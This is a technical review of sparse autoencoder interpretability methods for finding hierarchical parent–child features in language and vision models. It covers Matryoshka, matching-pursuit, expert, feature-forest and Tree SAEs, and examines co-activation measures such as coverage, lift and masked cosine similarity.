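The "short" latent in Gemma suggests that strengths can differ by this much or more, since the part specific to it was about eight times as long as the part it shared with "starts with S". At that ratio, a child contributes more than its parent if it occurs more than 1/64 as often. Individual words may usually be too rare to meet this threshold, but a common subclass of a weakly represented parent would meet it.

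The order also doesn't help when parent and child fall within the same level. In the Gemma dictionaries, no prefix separates any two of the first 2,048 latents, so either can absorb the other as easily as in a flat SAE. Using more levels or drawing the prefix sizes at random for each batch makes this less likely, but in tests by Bussmann and colleagues, random sizes did about as well as fixed ones, or slightly worse. Neither change stops a strong child from coming before its parent in the order.

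### Matching pursuit

A different approach puts the order into the encoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues build an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. The matching-pursuit encoder chooses them one at a time:

1. Start with the residual r = a − b, the part of the activation not yet explained.
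2. Find the latent whose decoder direction d has the largest inner product with r.
3. Add that inner product, d·r, to the latent's activation.
4. Subtract the latent's contribution, so that the new residual is r − (d·r)d.
5. Repeat until a set number of steps has passed or the residual is small enough.

With the faithful dictionary, a dog input has an inner product of 1 with both u and w. If the encoder takes u first, the residual is w, which the next step removes. Each choice depends on what earlier steps subtracted, so the encoder can detect features that no single linear map of the input would reveal.

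Costa, Fel and colleagues designed the method for a structure they call conditional orthogonality, which they base on the geometry of Park and colleagues. Each concept has a level in a hierarchy, and any two concepts at different levels have orthogonal directions. Concepts at the same level may overlap. For example, "animal" would be orthogonal to the parts that distinguish dogs and cats, while the directions for those parts could overlap. The definition depends only on level, so "animal" must also be orthogonal to a concept two levels down in an unrelated branch.

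The algorithm guarantees only that, after each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just chosen, because d·(r − (d·r)d) = d·r − d·r = 0 when d has unit length. The next latent need not be orthogonal to that direction. For example, if the encoder has subtracted u and the only remaining latent that contains w points along (u + w)/√2, it will choose that latent, whose cosine with u is 0.71. The guarantee also covers only the latest choice, although the researchers found that residuals were nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

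The procedure also doesn't rule out absorption by itself. Given the absorbed dictionary, it picks the latent along u + w for a dog and finishes in one step instead of two. The evidence for the claim that the method captures hierarchy comes mainly from a synthetic tree in which parents and children vary in strength, so one fixed mixture can't reconstruct both.

The evidence from pretrained vision models is less direct. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations from four models better than other SAEs did at equal sparsity. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions than theirs, but the latents it used together overlapped less. The researchers interpret this as conditional orthogonality. The algorithm would tend to produce this pattern anyway, because after the encoder subtracts a direction, similar directions have little left to match. On image and caption embeddings from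 CLIP, the SAE also found more latents that responded to both images and text, while standard SAEs mostly found latents that responded to only one. This does not show that some latents are more general versions of others.

The same tendency explains the empty graph that Grandien and colleagues obtained from this SAE on CLIP, since its training reduces the co-activation of similar latents. When they used a measure of similarity between activations instead, they got a graph, but its children were almost never more specific than their parents. The SAE may still represent a hierarchy that neither rule can detect. But the order in which it selects latents can't substitute for links between them, because that order depends on the size of the inner product, and a strong "dog" component will come before a weak "animal" one.

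### From levels to links

Even a perfectly ordered dictionary does not specify which child belongs to which parent. In the Gemma dictionaries, the first level has 2,048 latents and the second adds 4,096, so there are about 8.4 million possible pairs between those two levels alone, and the loss has no term for any of them. The loss also does not fix which features each level contains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

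Researchers therefore have to infer the links afterward, as they do for a flat dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues published trees inferred this way alongside their work on the children's-story model. They linked a latent to one in a wider SAE if the two activated similarly on the tokens where the candidate child fired. They warn against reading the trees as a full picture of the model's structure.

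Reduced absorption should make such a search easier, because an intact parent fires when its child does. But nested training also adds a source of false links. Bussmann and colleagues found that early latents fire more often than late ones, so an early latent will, by chance, fire on more of the inputs that activate any later latent.

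## Training with explicit parent–child links

A nested loss orders latents, but researchers still have to find the parent–child links afterward. Other designs build the links into the SAE, so each child latent has a specific parent during training. Researchers then don't need to search for parents, but they have to set part of the tree before training begins.

### A tree-shaped penalty

The idea predates SAEs. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, worked with sparse dictionaries whose entries form a tree that the researchers specify in advance. An entry may be active only if all its ancestors are:

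zⱼ ≠ 0 implies zₖ ≠ 0 for every ancestor k of j.

They encourage this with a penalty that takes the place of L1. Each entry has a group g, which contains that entry and all its descendants, and the penalty is

Ω(z) = Σ ω_g‖z_g‖, summed over all groups,

where z_g is the part of z inside the group, ω_g is a positive weight, and ‖·‖ is either the Euclidean length or the largest absolute value. A child belongs to its own group and to the group of every ancestor. Activating a child while its ancestors are inactive is therefore expensive, because it adds to several groups that would otherwise cost nothing.

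In the animal–dog example, the groups are {animal, dog} and {dog}. With weights of 1 and Euclidean lengths, the penalty for a dog is √2 + 1, or 2.41, in the faithful dictionary and √2 + √2, or 2.83, in the absorbed one. The L1 penalty was lower for the absorbed dictionary. But the Euclidean version still favors soft absorption. If the animal latent fires at strength 1 − δ on dogs and the dog latent makes up the difference, the penalty falls to a minimum of about 2.30 at δ ≈ 0.31. If we use the largest value in each group instead of its length, the penalty is 2√(1 + δ²), which is lowest when δ is zero. Both versions encourage the same rule about which latents are active, but they lead to different strengths and decoder directions.

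Jenatton and colleagues used the penalty to learn dictionaries of image patches and hierarchies of topics in text. They note that the learned entries have to match the imposed hierarchy because they adapt to it during training. This helps with reconstructing images, but a dictionary can also fit a given tree when the data lack that structure. They also note that the activity rule can break when activations must be nonnegative, as in most SAEs, because this constraint sets additional activations to zero. Two of the three SAE designs below enforce the rule with a hard gate instead.

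### A small SAE for each latent

The expert SAE (H-SAE) comes from Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. For each activation vector a, its top-level dictionary and the small expert SAEs attached to the latents work as follows:

1. The top-level encoder computes a strength zⱼ for every top-level latent and keeps the 32 largest.
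2. For each latent it keeps, a learned matrix Vⱼ maps a into a space of only four or eight dimensions.
3. The expert, which has 16 or 64 latents, encodes this short vector and keeps only its strongest latent.
4. A second matrix Uⱼ maps the expert's output back to full size, and the model adds it to the parent's own contribution.

The full reconstruction is

â = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼa)), summed over the active top-level latents,

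where dⱼ is the parent's decoder direction. The form follows Park and colleagues' geometry of a parent vector plus a refinement. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + 0.1‖a − â_top‖²

plus two small penalties, where â_top uses the top-level latents alone. The second error gives the parents a reason to reconstruct the input themselves, instead of serving only as switches for their experts.

Muchane and colleagues choose the shape of this tree. It has two levels, every parent has the same number of children, and each child belongs to one parent from the start. Training determines only what the latents represent. Three relations hold by construction: a child is never active without its parent, two children of the same parent are never active together, and every active parent selects a child. The last of these applies even to an animal of no particular kind, although the child's activation may then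 be tiny. In one test on the word "Queen", a parent for "king" words had an activation of 0.53, while its selected child had one of about −0.001. (The encoder lets slightly negative values through.)

The gate does not tie the child's strength to the parent's. The expert receives the whole activation vector, with the parent's contribution still included, so it can supply part of the animal direction while the animal latent fires weakly. The top-level error discourages this, since the error for a dog is 1 when the animal latent fires fully and almost 2 when it barely fires, but that term has a weight of only 0.1. On CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found that parent and child strengths were poorly correlated, so soft absorption can persist even when coverage is perfect.

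Muchane and colleagues trained the expert SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed these activations better than flat TopK SAEs did. On the first-letter benchmark, it had less absorption, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary widened.

They also tested whether the SAE uses the same latents for the same content in different languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight latents in the expert SAE and 3.1 in the flat SAE. The expert SAE also had more overlap for every other pair of languages. This result and the absorption result suggest that the design yields more general latents, but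 neither experiment tested whether a child latent belongs under its parent.

Muchane and colleagues give examples of the links. A parent for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage, and a parent for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who". Other children are harder to describe as special cases. The "airports" parent has a child for airport size, and the "Bay Area" parent has one for Stanford, which is in the Bay Area but is not a kind of Bay Area. The loss does not distinguish subtypes of the parent from things that merely occur with it. The examples shown are also ones in which the child was strongly active, and without a count over all links, we can't tell from them how common sensible children are.

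Before training the expert SAE on Gemma's unembedding vectors, the researchers rescaled the vectors to have equal variance in every direction. In an ablation without this step, the latents had no coherent meaning. Park and colleagues' theory gives a reason to rescale, but the ablation is a further reason for caution, because whether the same architecture produces a readable tree from the same vectors can depend on how they are scaled before training.

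In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) changed the design so that several children of one parent can be active together. They trained this version on the embeddings of a model that had learned broad concepts from human labels. On a synthetic kitchen dataset, they matched most of the known ingredient varieties, such as red apples, to latents at the lower level. The human labels fixed the top of the hierarchy, so the lower levels are the informative part.

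### A forest across several dictionaries

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents the feature-forest SAE (HSAE), which is a series of dictionaries rather than one dictionary divided into parents and children. The main version has four dictionaries, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each dictionary has its own encoder and decoder and reconstructs the whole activation with about 50 active latents. A link connects a latent in one dictionary to a parent in the next smaller one.

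Each training step computes all four reconstructions and adds up their errors and sparsity penalties. The total also includes a structural constraint loss, which penalizes poor alignment between parents and their assigned children. A random perturbation with a 5% substitution rate strengthens the alignment further. Every 5,000 steps, the algorithm reassigns parents by the similarity of encoder directions. It leaves the 20% of latents with the weakest matches unassigned, so that a latent with no suitable parent can stay outside the tree.

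This arrangement treats absorption differently from the expert SAE. Suppose the smaller dictionary has one animal latent along u, while the larger one has a latent along u and a dog latent along (u + w)/√2, which has absorbed "animal". Both latents in the larger dictionary can be children of the smaller dictionary's animal latent, because it is active on every input that activates either of them. The forest therefore contains an intact parent even though the larger dictionary does not. The smaller dictionary is still liable to hedging, and one of its latents can absorb another.

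The researchers fix the number of levels and the size of each dictionary, and the algorithm chooses the links. Each latent has at most one parent. Linked latents have similar encoder directions because the algorithm uses that similarity to choose the links. But a child can be active while its parent is inactive, so the coverage figure could have been low.

To measure what joint training adds, Luo and colleagues trained four separate SAEs of the same sizes and linked their latents afterward by the same similarity rule. They report coverage and a count of mismatches between a parent's real activity and the prediction that it is active whenever at least one of its children is.

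| Source of activations | Coverage, feature forest | Coverage, separate SAEs | Mismatches, feature forest | Mismatches, separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% | 23.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% | 28.7 | 46.4 |

Joint training improved every figure, but some improvement was to be expected because the loss rewards agreement between parents and children. In an ablation on layer 13, the constraint alone reduced the mismatches from 36.1 to 22.2, and the perturbation alone to 29.7. Both sides of the comparison use the same activations, so it measures how training changes the links but cannot show whether the network contains the hierarchy.

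The high coverage in the separate SAEs also needs careful interpretation. An average latent in the smallest dictionary is active on only about 2% of tokens, so 66% is far above chance for unrelated latents. But latents with similar encoder directions tend to respond to the same inputs, so a rule that links latents by encoder similarity will find a good deal of coverage even in activations with no hierarchy.

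Luo and colleagues conclude from the table that their method doesn't depend on the model architecture. The method's advantage over separate SAEs holds for Qwen, but coverage is less than half that in Gemma, and about two thirds of the time a Qwen child feature is active, its parent is not. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether such misalignments come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

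Reconstruction is a check on the imposed tree because the alignment terms do not reward it. If the tree conflicted badly with the activations, imposing it should make reconstruction worse. At the chosen settings, the feature forest and the separate SAEs both explained 71% of the variance on layer 13, and reconstruction suffered only when the constraint or the perturbation was much stronger. The constraint is therefore compatible with the activations, but this is a limited finding because many dictionaries reconstruct about equally well, and the constraint may select one of them. The faithful and absorbed dictionaries, for example, reconstruct exactly equally well.

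Although reducing absorption was not an explicit goal, the feature forest had an absorption score of 0.08 at 16,384 latents, half the 0.16 of the separate SAE of that size. At 2,048 latents, its score was slightly worse, 0.017 against 0.012. On other benchmarks, it did better on sparse probing at the largest size but worse on spurious correlation removal.

Luo and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3-Max, to judge 5,000 linked pairs from examples of text that activated each latent. It found a parent–child relationship more often in the feature forest than among the links between separate SAEs. But it gave only a yes-or-no answer with a confidence level and did not have to identify the parent, so a pair could pass even if its "child" was the more general latent.

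Their examples include a root for expressions of time that divides into daily and longer timescales. The daily branch divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of a day such as the morning. When they plotted activations in two dimensions, those for sibling latents clustered together. The assignment rule helps explain this, since siblings have encoder directions similar to their shared parent's.

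Tests of the tree's shape give limited evidence about how the network organizes concepts. Allowing at most two children per parent raised the mismatches from 21.3 to 22.8, which Luo and colleagues read as a sign that concepts naturally divide into more than two parts. But each dictionary has twice as many latents as the one before, so parents average at most two children with or without the cap. The cap also forces some latents under less similar parents, which could increase mismatches whatever the true shape. Freezing the links early in training gave 24.2 mismatches, and forcing every latent to have a parent gave 24.0. Both results favor flexible assignment, but neither shows that a particular tree matches the network's own structure.

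### A gated tree in one dictionary

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, combine a hard gate like the expert SAE's with the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE. They divide a single dictionary into two or four layers and assign each latent a parent in some earlier layer, or an imaginary root that is always active. (These are layers of the SAE, not of the language model.) If p is the parent of latent i, the gated activation is

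fᵢ*(a) = fᵢ(a) if p is the root or fₚ*(a) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

A latent can be active only if all its ancestors are, because the parent's activation has already been gated. This is Jenatton and colleagues' rule. A fixed number of latents may be active in each layer (26 and 6 in the sparsest two-layer version).

If âₜ is what layer t adds to the reconstruction, the cumulative training loss is

Σ ‖a − (â₁ + … + âₗ)‖², summed over every layer l,

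plus a term that encourages inactive latents to reconstruct what the others miss.

In the animal–dog example, the gate and this loss together rule out the absorbed dictionary. If the animal latent does not fire on dogs, the gate turns off the dog latent too, and neither layer reconstructs anything. The average total error is then 0.20, against 0.05 for the faithful dictionary. The loss also penalizes soft absorption, since an animal latent that fires at 1 − δ on dogs raises the first layer's error on each dog from 1 to 1 + δ². But this protection requires the dog latent to be a child of the animal latent. If the dog latent is attached to the root or shares a layer with the animal latent, no gate connects them. Hedging also remains, because the loss has the same form as the one used for nested dictionary sizes.

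The researchers choose the number and sizes of the layers, and an algorithm revises the links. For each possible parent, it first adds up the training loss on all inputs where that parent is active. This total, C, is high for latents that fire often or on badly reconstructed inputs. The algorithm then divides each parent's C by its number of children, k, and looks for the numbers of children that make the lowest C/k as high as possible. For example, if two parents have totals of 12 and 5 and there are three children to place, two go to the first parent and one to the second, giving C/k values of 6 and 5. Finally, the algorithm moves dead children, those inactive for more than 10 million tokens, to parents that have fewer than their target number. It repeats this every 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

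This procedure does not use the meaning of a latent when moving it to a new parent. After the move, the latent trains only on inputs where its new parent is active, so it learns whatever reduces the error on those inputs. Under "animal", that could be dogs or a writing style common in articles about animals. The number of children under a parent depends on how often the parent fires and how large the errors are, so it is not evidence about the network.

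Coverage is 100% by construction, and Cao and colleagues argue that coverage alone can link unrelated latents, so they propose a second requirement. They train a linear probe to detect when the child is active, then compare the probe's direction with the decoder directions of both parent and child. The lower of the two similarities is the pair's reconstruction score. In the faithful dictionary, the probe for dogs should point roughly along u + w, so both similarities are about 0.71. A pair whose parent has no component in that direction would score near zero.

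The paper states that the gate and the cumulative loss together guarantee that the parent aligns with the child's concept. The proof covers only inputs with that concept. If Sₚ and S_c are the similarities of the parent and child decoder directions to the concept, and the two directions are orthogonal, the loss is approximately

2 − 2Sₚ² − S_c².

This penalizes an unrelated parent, but the loss is lowest at Sₚ = 1 and S_c = 0, when the parent represents the child's concept by itself and the child adds nothing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this outcome. An animal latent stays general because it must also reconstruct cats and horses, a requirement the proof leaves out. Training therefore encourages a high reconstruction score but does not ensure it for any particular pair.

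Cao and colleagues tested Tree SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 24,576 latents. They sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary and counted a parent–child pair as hierarchical if both decoder directions were among the five most correlated with the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more hierarchical pairs than flat TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs. Within a Tree SAE, the stored links met this criterion slightly more often than links found by a co-activation search.

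Passing this test by chance is unlikely, since only five of 24,576 directions qualify, but the gate makes passing easier. Every input that activates a child also activates its parent, while most other inputs do not activate the parent, so a probe that separates the two groups can use the parent's direction. Passing shows that parent and child have something in common on the child's inputs, but not that the child is a more specific version of the parent.

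On absorption and feature splitting, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and clearly better than flat ones. Their advantage over Matryoshka SAEs appeared mainly in small dictionaries of 6,144 latents. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that siblings represent different cases of the parent. The sparsity limits explain part of this low rate. With 26 active latents in the first layer and only 6 in the second, most active parents have no active child, so few can have two.

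The main drawback of the gate is dead latents. A child under a rarely active parent receives few training updates, and Cao and colleagues report that their SAEs have many more dead latents than other designs. In a four-layer run, reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero in every layer, compared with 8% in one layer without it. That run used the extra loss term for inactive latents in all layers. The main experiments used it only in the first, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, the algorithm also attaches the remaining dead latents to the root, so they can fire without the gate's restriction but no longer have a parent in the tree. Cao and colleagues also report that some links still fail their reconstruction requirement, and they suggest that a softer gate might reduce the number of dead latents.

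### Children with several parents

The expert SAE, the feature forest and the Tree SAE all give a latent at most one parent, so a concept that belongs under two parents must lose one of its links or appear in the dictionary twice. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a newer design in which training can assign several parents to one child.

Its worked example is a latent from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B that was active on only 484 of about 4.9 million tokens. Training gave it three parents, one of which responds to "appeal" and "appellant", words that overlap with those that activate the child. The best single parent accounted for only about a quarter of the child's contribution on held-out text. All three parents were active together on more than 90% of the child's tokens, and their joint activity identified those tokens much more specifically than any one parent did. Some of that gain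 is expected, because three latents are active together less often than any one of them. But if such cases are common, a single-parent design would miss real relations, and the omissions would not be visible in its output because every latent has at most one parent by construction.

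## Recovering parent–child links from co-activation

Unlike the designs in the previous section, most dictionaries are trained without links between latents. Researchers who want a tree from one of these dictionaries usually look for latents that are active together. If "animal" is a parent of "dog", the animal latent should be active wherever the dog latent is. This search needs only a record of which latents are active on which inputs, so it works on any SAE. But the record doesn't capture much of what makes one concept a case of another.

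### The procedure

Grandien and colleagues built their CLIP graphs from dictionaries of 6,144 latents as follows:

1. Run the SAE on 500,000 images and record the 64 strongest latents on each.
2. Drop latents that are active on fewer than 20 images.
3. For every ordered pair of remaining latents, estimate P(parent active | child active), which is the activation coverage.
4. Link the pair if coverage reaches 0.9.
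5. Remove roots with fewer than five descendants, then remove any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary (about 307 latents).
6. Delete redundant links. If animal leads to dog and dog leads to poodle, a direct link from animal to poodle adds nothing.

Step 2 guards against coincidental links. If a latent fires on only three images, an unrelated latent that is active on 20% of images has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of covering all three, so 5,000 such rare latents would give it about 40 false children. With 20 images, the probability of reaching 90% coverage by chance is negligible. Step 5 is meant to remove latents that fire on almost every image, which are often noise. It would also remove a real parent with enough children, such as "animal" in a dictionary trained on wildlife photographs.

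The direction of a link depends only on which latent activates more often. If n inputs activate both latents, coverage is n divided by the child's count, so it is always higher when the more frequent latent is treated as the parent. This is reliable for true features, since a parent is present at least as often as its child, but less reliable for latents, because absorption can make a parent latent rarer than a common child.

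Near-duplicates cause a different problem, since each covers the other and either could be mistaken for the parent. Grandien and colleagues checked for them by dividing the number of inputs that activate both of two siblings by the number that activate at least one. In the nested-sparsity SAE, which gave the deepest graph, about 1,700 latents scored above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The average score was 0.07 at the top level and nearly 0.5 at the next three, so some of that graph's depth may come from near-duplicates.

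### Taking strength into account

Grandien and colleagues took their coverage formula from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, who weight each input by how strongly the child fires:

C(p, c) = Σ a_c over inputs where p and c are both active ÷ Σ a_c over all inputs where c is active.

Here a_c is the child's activation, so the child's weak activations, which are more likely to be noise, count for little. Wittenmayer and colleagues applied this to a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, trained on CLIP representations of small image patches, and linked pairs that scored at least 0.75. They chose this threshold by inspecting the resulting hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children, so their links look plausible partly because of how the threshold was chosen.

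The researchers checked the links in two ways. In a user study, people rated most of the linked pairs as mostly or fully related. The study also included random pairs, but anyone who scored one above 3 out of 5 was excluded, so these pairs can't be used to tell how high unrelated latents would normally score. In the second check, a language model judged 1,000 links from example images. It found that both latents represented a coherent concept in 727 links, and that 376 of those had a clear parent and child. The graph had the direction right in 300 of the 376, or 80%. But nearly half of the 727 coherent pairs had no clear parent–child relation, even though the judge could count a part, such as a dog's tail, as a child.

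Masked cosine similarity is an older alternative, and Bussmann and colleagues used a version of it for their published trees. It compares the two latents' strengths only on inputs where the child is active:

MCS(p, c) = Σ aₚa_c ÷ (√Σ aₚ² · √Σ a_c²), with every sum over those inputs.

Masked cosine similarity detects soft absorption that coverage misses. Suppose the child fires at strengths 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs. A parent that also fires at 1, 2 and 3 scores 1, while one that fires at 3, 2 and 1 scores 0.71, even though coverage is 100% in both cases. But a parent that fires at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 also scores 1, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale. Bussmann and colleagues therefore scale the score by the latents' maximum activations.

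Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the formula on their Tree SAEs, with or without this scaling and using either activation strengths or binary activations (1 for active, 0 for inactive). The unscaled binary version found the most pairs that met their criterion for a hierarchy, and the scaled version with activation strengths found the fewest. The unscaled binary version reduces to the square root of coverage, so it ranks candidate parents exactly as coverage does.

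The choice of measure matters more for some dictionaries than for others. When Grandien and colleagues replaced coverage with masked cosine similarity, the main differences between SAE designs remained. For the matching-pursuit SAE, however, the new graph linked parents and children whose average coverage was only 12%, meaning that a typical parent was inactive on most of its child's inputs.

### A missed parent and a false one

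Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in every language-model SAE they tested, makes coverage miss real links. Suppose the animal latent does not fire on 30% of the inputs that activate the dog latent. Coverage is then 0.70, so a true parent falls below a threshold of 0.75. Weighting by activation strength can make this worse. If the dog latent fires twice as strongly where it has absorbed "animal", the weighted score is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 2), or 0.54.

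Latents that are active on nearly every input cause the opposite error, false parents. A latent that is active on 95% of inputs has a coverage of about 0.95 by chance, which passes either threshold. Lowering the threshold to recover "animal" would admit even more of these false parents.

Dividing coverage by the parent's base rate, the share of all inputs on which it is active, separates the two cases. The result, often called lift, is 1 when the latents are independent. In the standard example, animals appear on 20% of inputs and dogs on 5%, so an animal latent that is inactive on 30% of dog inputs is active on 18.5% of all inputs. Its lift over "dog" is 0.70 ÷ 0.185, or 3.8. The latent that is nearly always active has a lift of 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1.

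A permutation test serves the same purpose and also accounts for sample size. Researchers shuffle the parent's activations across inputs, which preserves its base rate but breaks any connection with the child, and then recompute coverage. Repeating this many times shows how much coverage to expect by chance. The table gives the results for a child active on 100 inputs, including a third case discussed below.

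| | Animal, silent on 30% of dogs | Unrelated latent, active on 95% of inputs | Latent active on 20% of inputs, with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Lift | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Child inputs covered | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| Expected after shuffling | 18.5 ± 3.9 | 95 ± 2.2 | 20 ± 4 |

Lift can't replace coverage, though, because it is symmetric and so doesn't indicate which latent is the parent. It also exaggerates rare coincidences. If two latents are each active on 20 of 500,000 inputs and share one of them, coverage is 5% but lift is 1,250. Yet a real parent that is active on half of all inputs can never have a lift above 2. A sensible rule therefore requires coverage that is both reasonably high and higher than chance would produce.

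Testing every pair in a dictionary of 24,576 latents means testing about 600 million ordered pairs, so a test that wrongly passes one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce some 600,000 false links. Shuffling individual tokens can also make the test too lenient, because latents tend to fire in bursts within a document. Two latents that both respond to legal documents will overlap far more than shuffled ones, even if neither is the parent of the other. Shuffling activations in whole-document blocks gives a stricter null model.

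### Two false parents in Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues describe a case that resembles the third column of the table. Latent 3098 in one of their Tree SAEs was active on 20% of test tokens and had no interpretable meaning. Its decoder direction lay close to the main axis of variation among the activations. Even so, it had perfect coverage of most of the more specific latents they regard as its children.

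Cao and colleagues attribute this to the latent's density, but density alone would give about 20% coverage. Something else must raise it to 100%, possibly the Tree SAE's gate, which guarantees full coverage for assigned links. Correcting for the base rate doesn't remove this false parent, because its lift is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5, the same as for an intact animal latent and "dog".

In their other case, weak activations produced a false child. Latent 1343 fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". A coverage search gave it three children: two specialized time latents and one that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The political latent had perfect coverage because the time latent was slightly active on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero. The weighting used by Wittenmayer and colleagues would not correct this, since it depends on the child's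 activation strength and not the parent's. Requiring a minimum activation from the parent would remove the false child, but it would also remove real children whose parent fires weakly because of soft absorption.

### The reconstruction condition

To reject such parents, Cao and colleagues combine coverage with their reconstruction score,

S(p, c) = min(d*·d_c, d*·dₚ),

where dₚ and d_c are the two decoder directions and d* is the direction of the probe trained to detect the child, all of unit length. The minimum means that one good match can't make up for a bad one.

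The child's own encoder direction is a poor substitute for a trained probe as d*, because training turns it away from the parent. Cao and colleagues calculate that it is approximately d_c − k·dₚ, where k is the inner product of the two decoder directions. Its inner product with dₚ is then k − k = 0, so a true parent would score no better than a false one. Comparing the two decoder directions is also uninformative, since the average size of k among pairs with perfect coverage was only 0.04 in a Tree SAE and 0.06 in a flat one.

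The score therefore depends on how the probe is trained. In the animal–dog example, the average dog activation is u + w, and the average of all other inputs is 0.16u. A probe that points along the difference, 0.84u + w, has a cosine of 0.64 with "animal" and 0.77 with the dog part, so the pair scores 0.64. But a probe that separates dogs from everything else by the widest possible margin points along w alone, because u doesn't help to tell dogs from other animals, and the true parent scores zero. The true parent also scores zero if the probe compares dogs only with other animals.

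In their examples, the probes did retain the shared direction. The time latent matched the probes for its two time-related children much better than the probe for its political child. Cao and colleagues also took the ten latents that latent 3098 covered best and ranked the whole dictionary by similarity to each one's probe. Latent 3098 ranked only within the top 20,000 of 24,576. They found similar failures in a Matryoshka SAE, where one unrelated child had a coverage of 0.98. Coverage is still informative on average. In flat TopK SAEs, the pairs with the highest coverage met the reconstruction condition most often.

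The reconstruction condition can't replace coverage either. One of the time latent's genuine children represents "Monday". In a ranking of all latents by similarity to that child's probe, the time latent came third, behind another latent that fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes. The prefix latent probably ranked higher because "Monday" begins with "Mon". It would be the better parent by reconstruction score alone, so coverage is needed to rule it out.

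### Trees and conditional graphs

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, Ye and colleagues (2024) looked for groups they call feature families, each with a frequently active parent and several rarer children. They worked with embeddings, each a single vector summarizing a whole text. A longer paper by the same team, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes TopK SAEs trained on the embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts in astrophysics and computer science.

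To find the families, they counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same abstract, adjusted the counts for how often each latent fired overall, and discarded weak connections. They then built a maximum spanning tree, which links the latents through the strongest connections that don't form a loop, and followed its branches to collect each family.

A maximum spanning tree can't contain loops, so its tree shape is not evidence of a hierarchy in the data. It also discards a real link if a latent has two parents that are already connected. Ye and colleagues compared how often parents fired with their children and how often siblings fired together. This is a better test, since siblings are often alternatives, but it also needs a correction for base rates. Suppose one latent is active on 20% of inputs and two others are each active on 1%, and all three are unrelated. By chance alone,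 the first will fire on 20% of the inputs that activate each of the other two, while those two will fire on only 1% of each other's.

Another approach tests whether two latents still depend on each other once the rest are known. Poodle and animal latents fire together, but if we know that the dog latent is active, the animal latent gives no further information about poodles. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) estimates these dependencies with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The method predicts each latent from a shortlist of others and links it to those with nonzero coefficients. On Gemma Scope SAEs, it produced sparse graphs that often connected latents with related meanings. Neither the similarity of the latents' decoder directions nor the correlation between their activations explained the graphs well.

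*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a very similar procedure in more detail and shows why the null model matters. The researcher drew 30 random samples of activations from one layer of Gemma 2 27B and ran the same procedure on shuffled copies. About 205,000 links appeared in at least one sample, but 196,000 were expected by chance, based on the shuffled copies. Of the 57,000 that appeared in at least two samples, only about 2,000 were expected by chance, and 302 links appeared in all 30 samples.

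These links have no direction, so they would need a further rule to become a hierarchy. Even a strong link may not be hierarchical. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters of co-occurring latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B that together map out an interpretable subspace, especially in small SAEs. The latents in such a cluster may represent different positions along one range of meanings, with none more general than the rest.

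### Hierarchy and collocation

Even with a perfect dictionary and unlimited data, coverage would not distinguish a hierarchy from a collocation (things that regularly occur together). Suppose veterinary records make up 20% of the tokens in the earlier corpus, where dogs appear only in those records. A latent for veterinary records then has the same co-activation statistics with "dog" as "animal" does in the standard example. It is active on 20% of inputs, covers all of the dog latent's activations and has a lift of 5. Any score calculated from these counts will therefore be the same for both latents, whatever the threshold or correction.

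The reconstruction condition doesn't solve this problem. If the network represents "veterinary record" along a direction v on each of those tokens, the average dog activation contains v as well as w. The probe will then point partly along v, and the record latent will pass for the same reason that the animal latent does. The condition can reject a parent that is only faintly or incidentally active, but not one that the network strongly represents on the same tokens as the child.

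Latents can also co-occur because of how a word is written. A comment on *Broken Latents*, a study of co-occurring features in SAEs, describes a group of latents for days of the week with an apparent parent whose activation depended on whether the token included a space, as in " Monday" compared with "Monday". Most words in running text follow a space, so such a latent could have high coverage of the day latents without representing anything more general.

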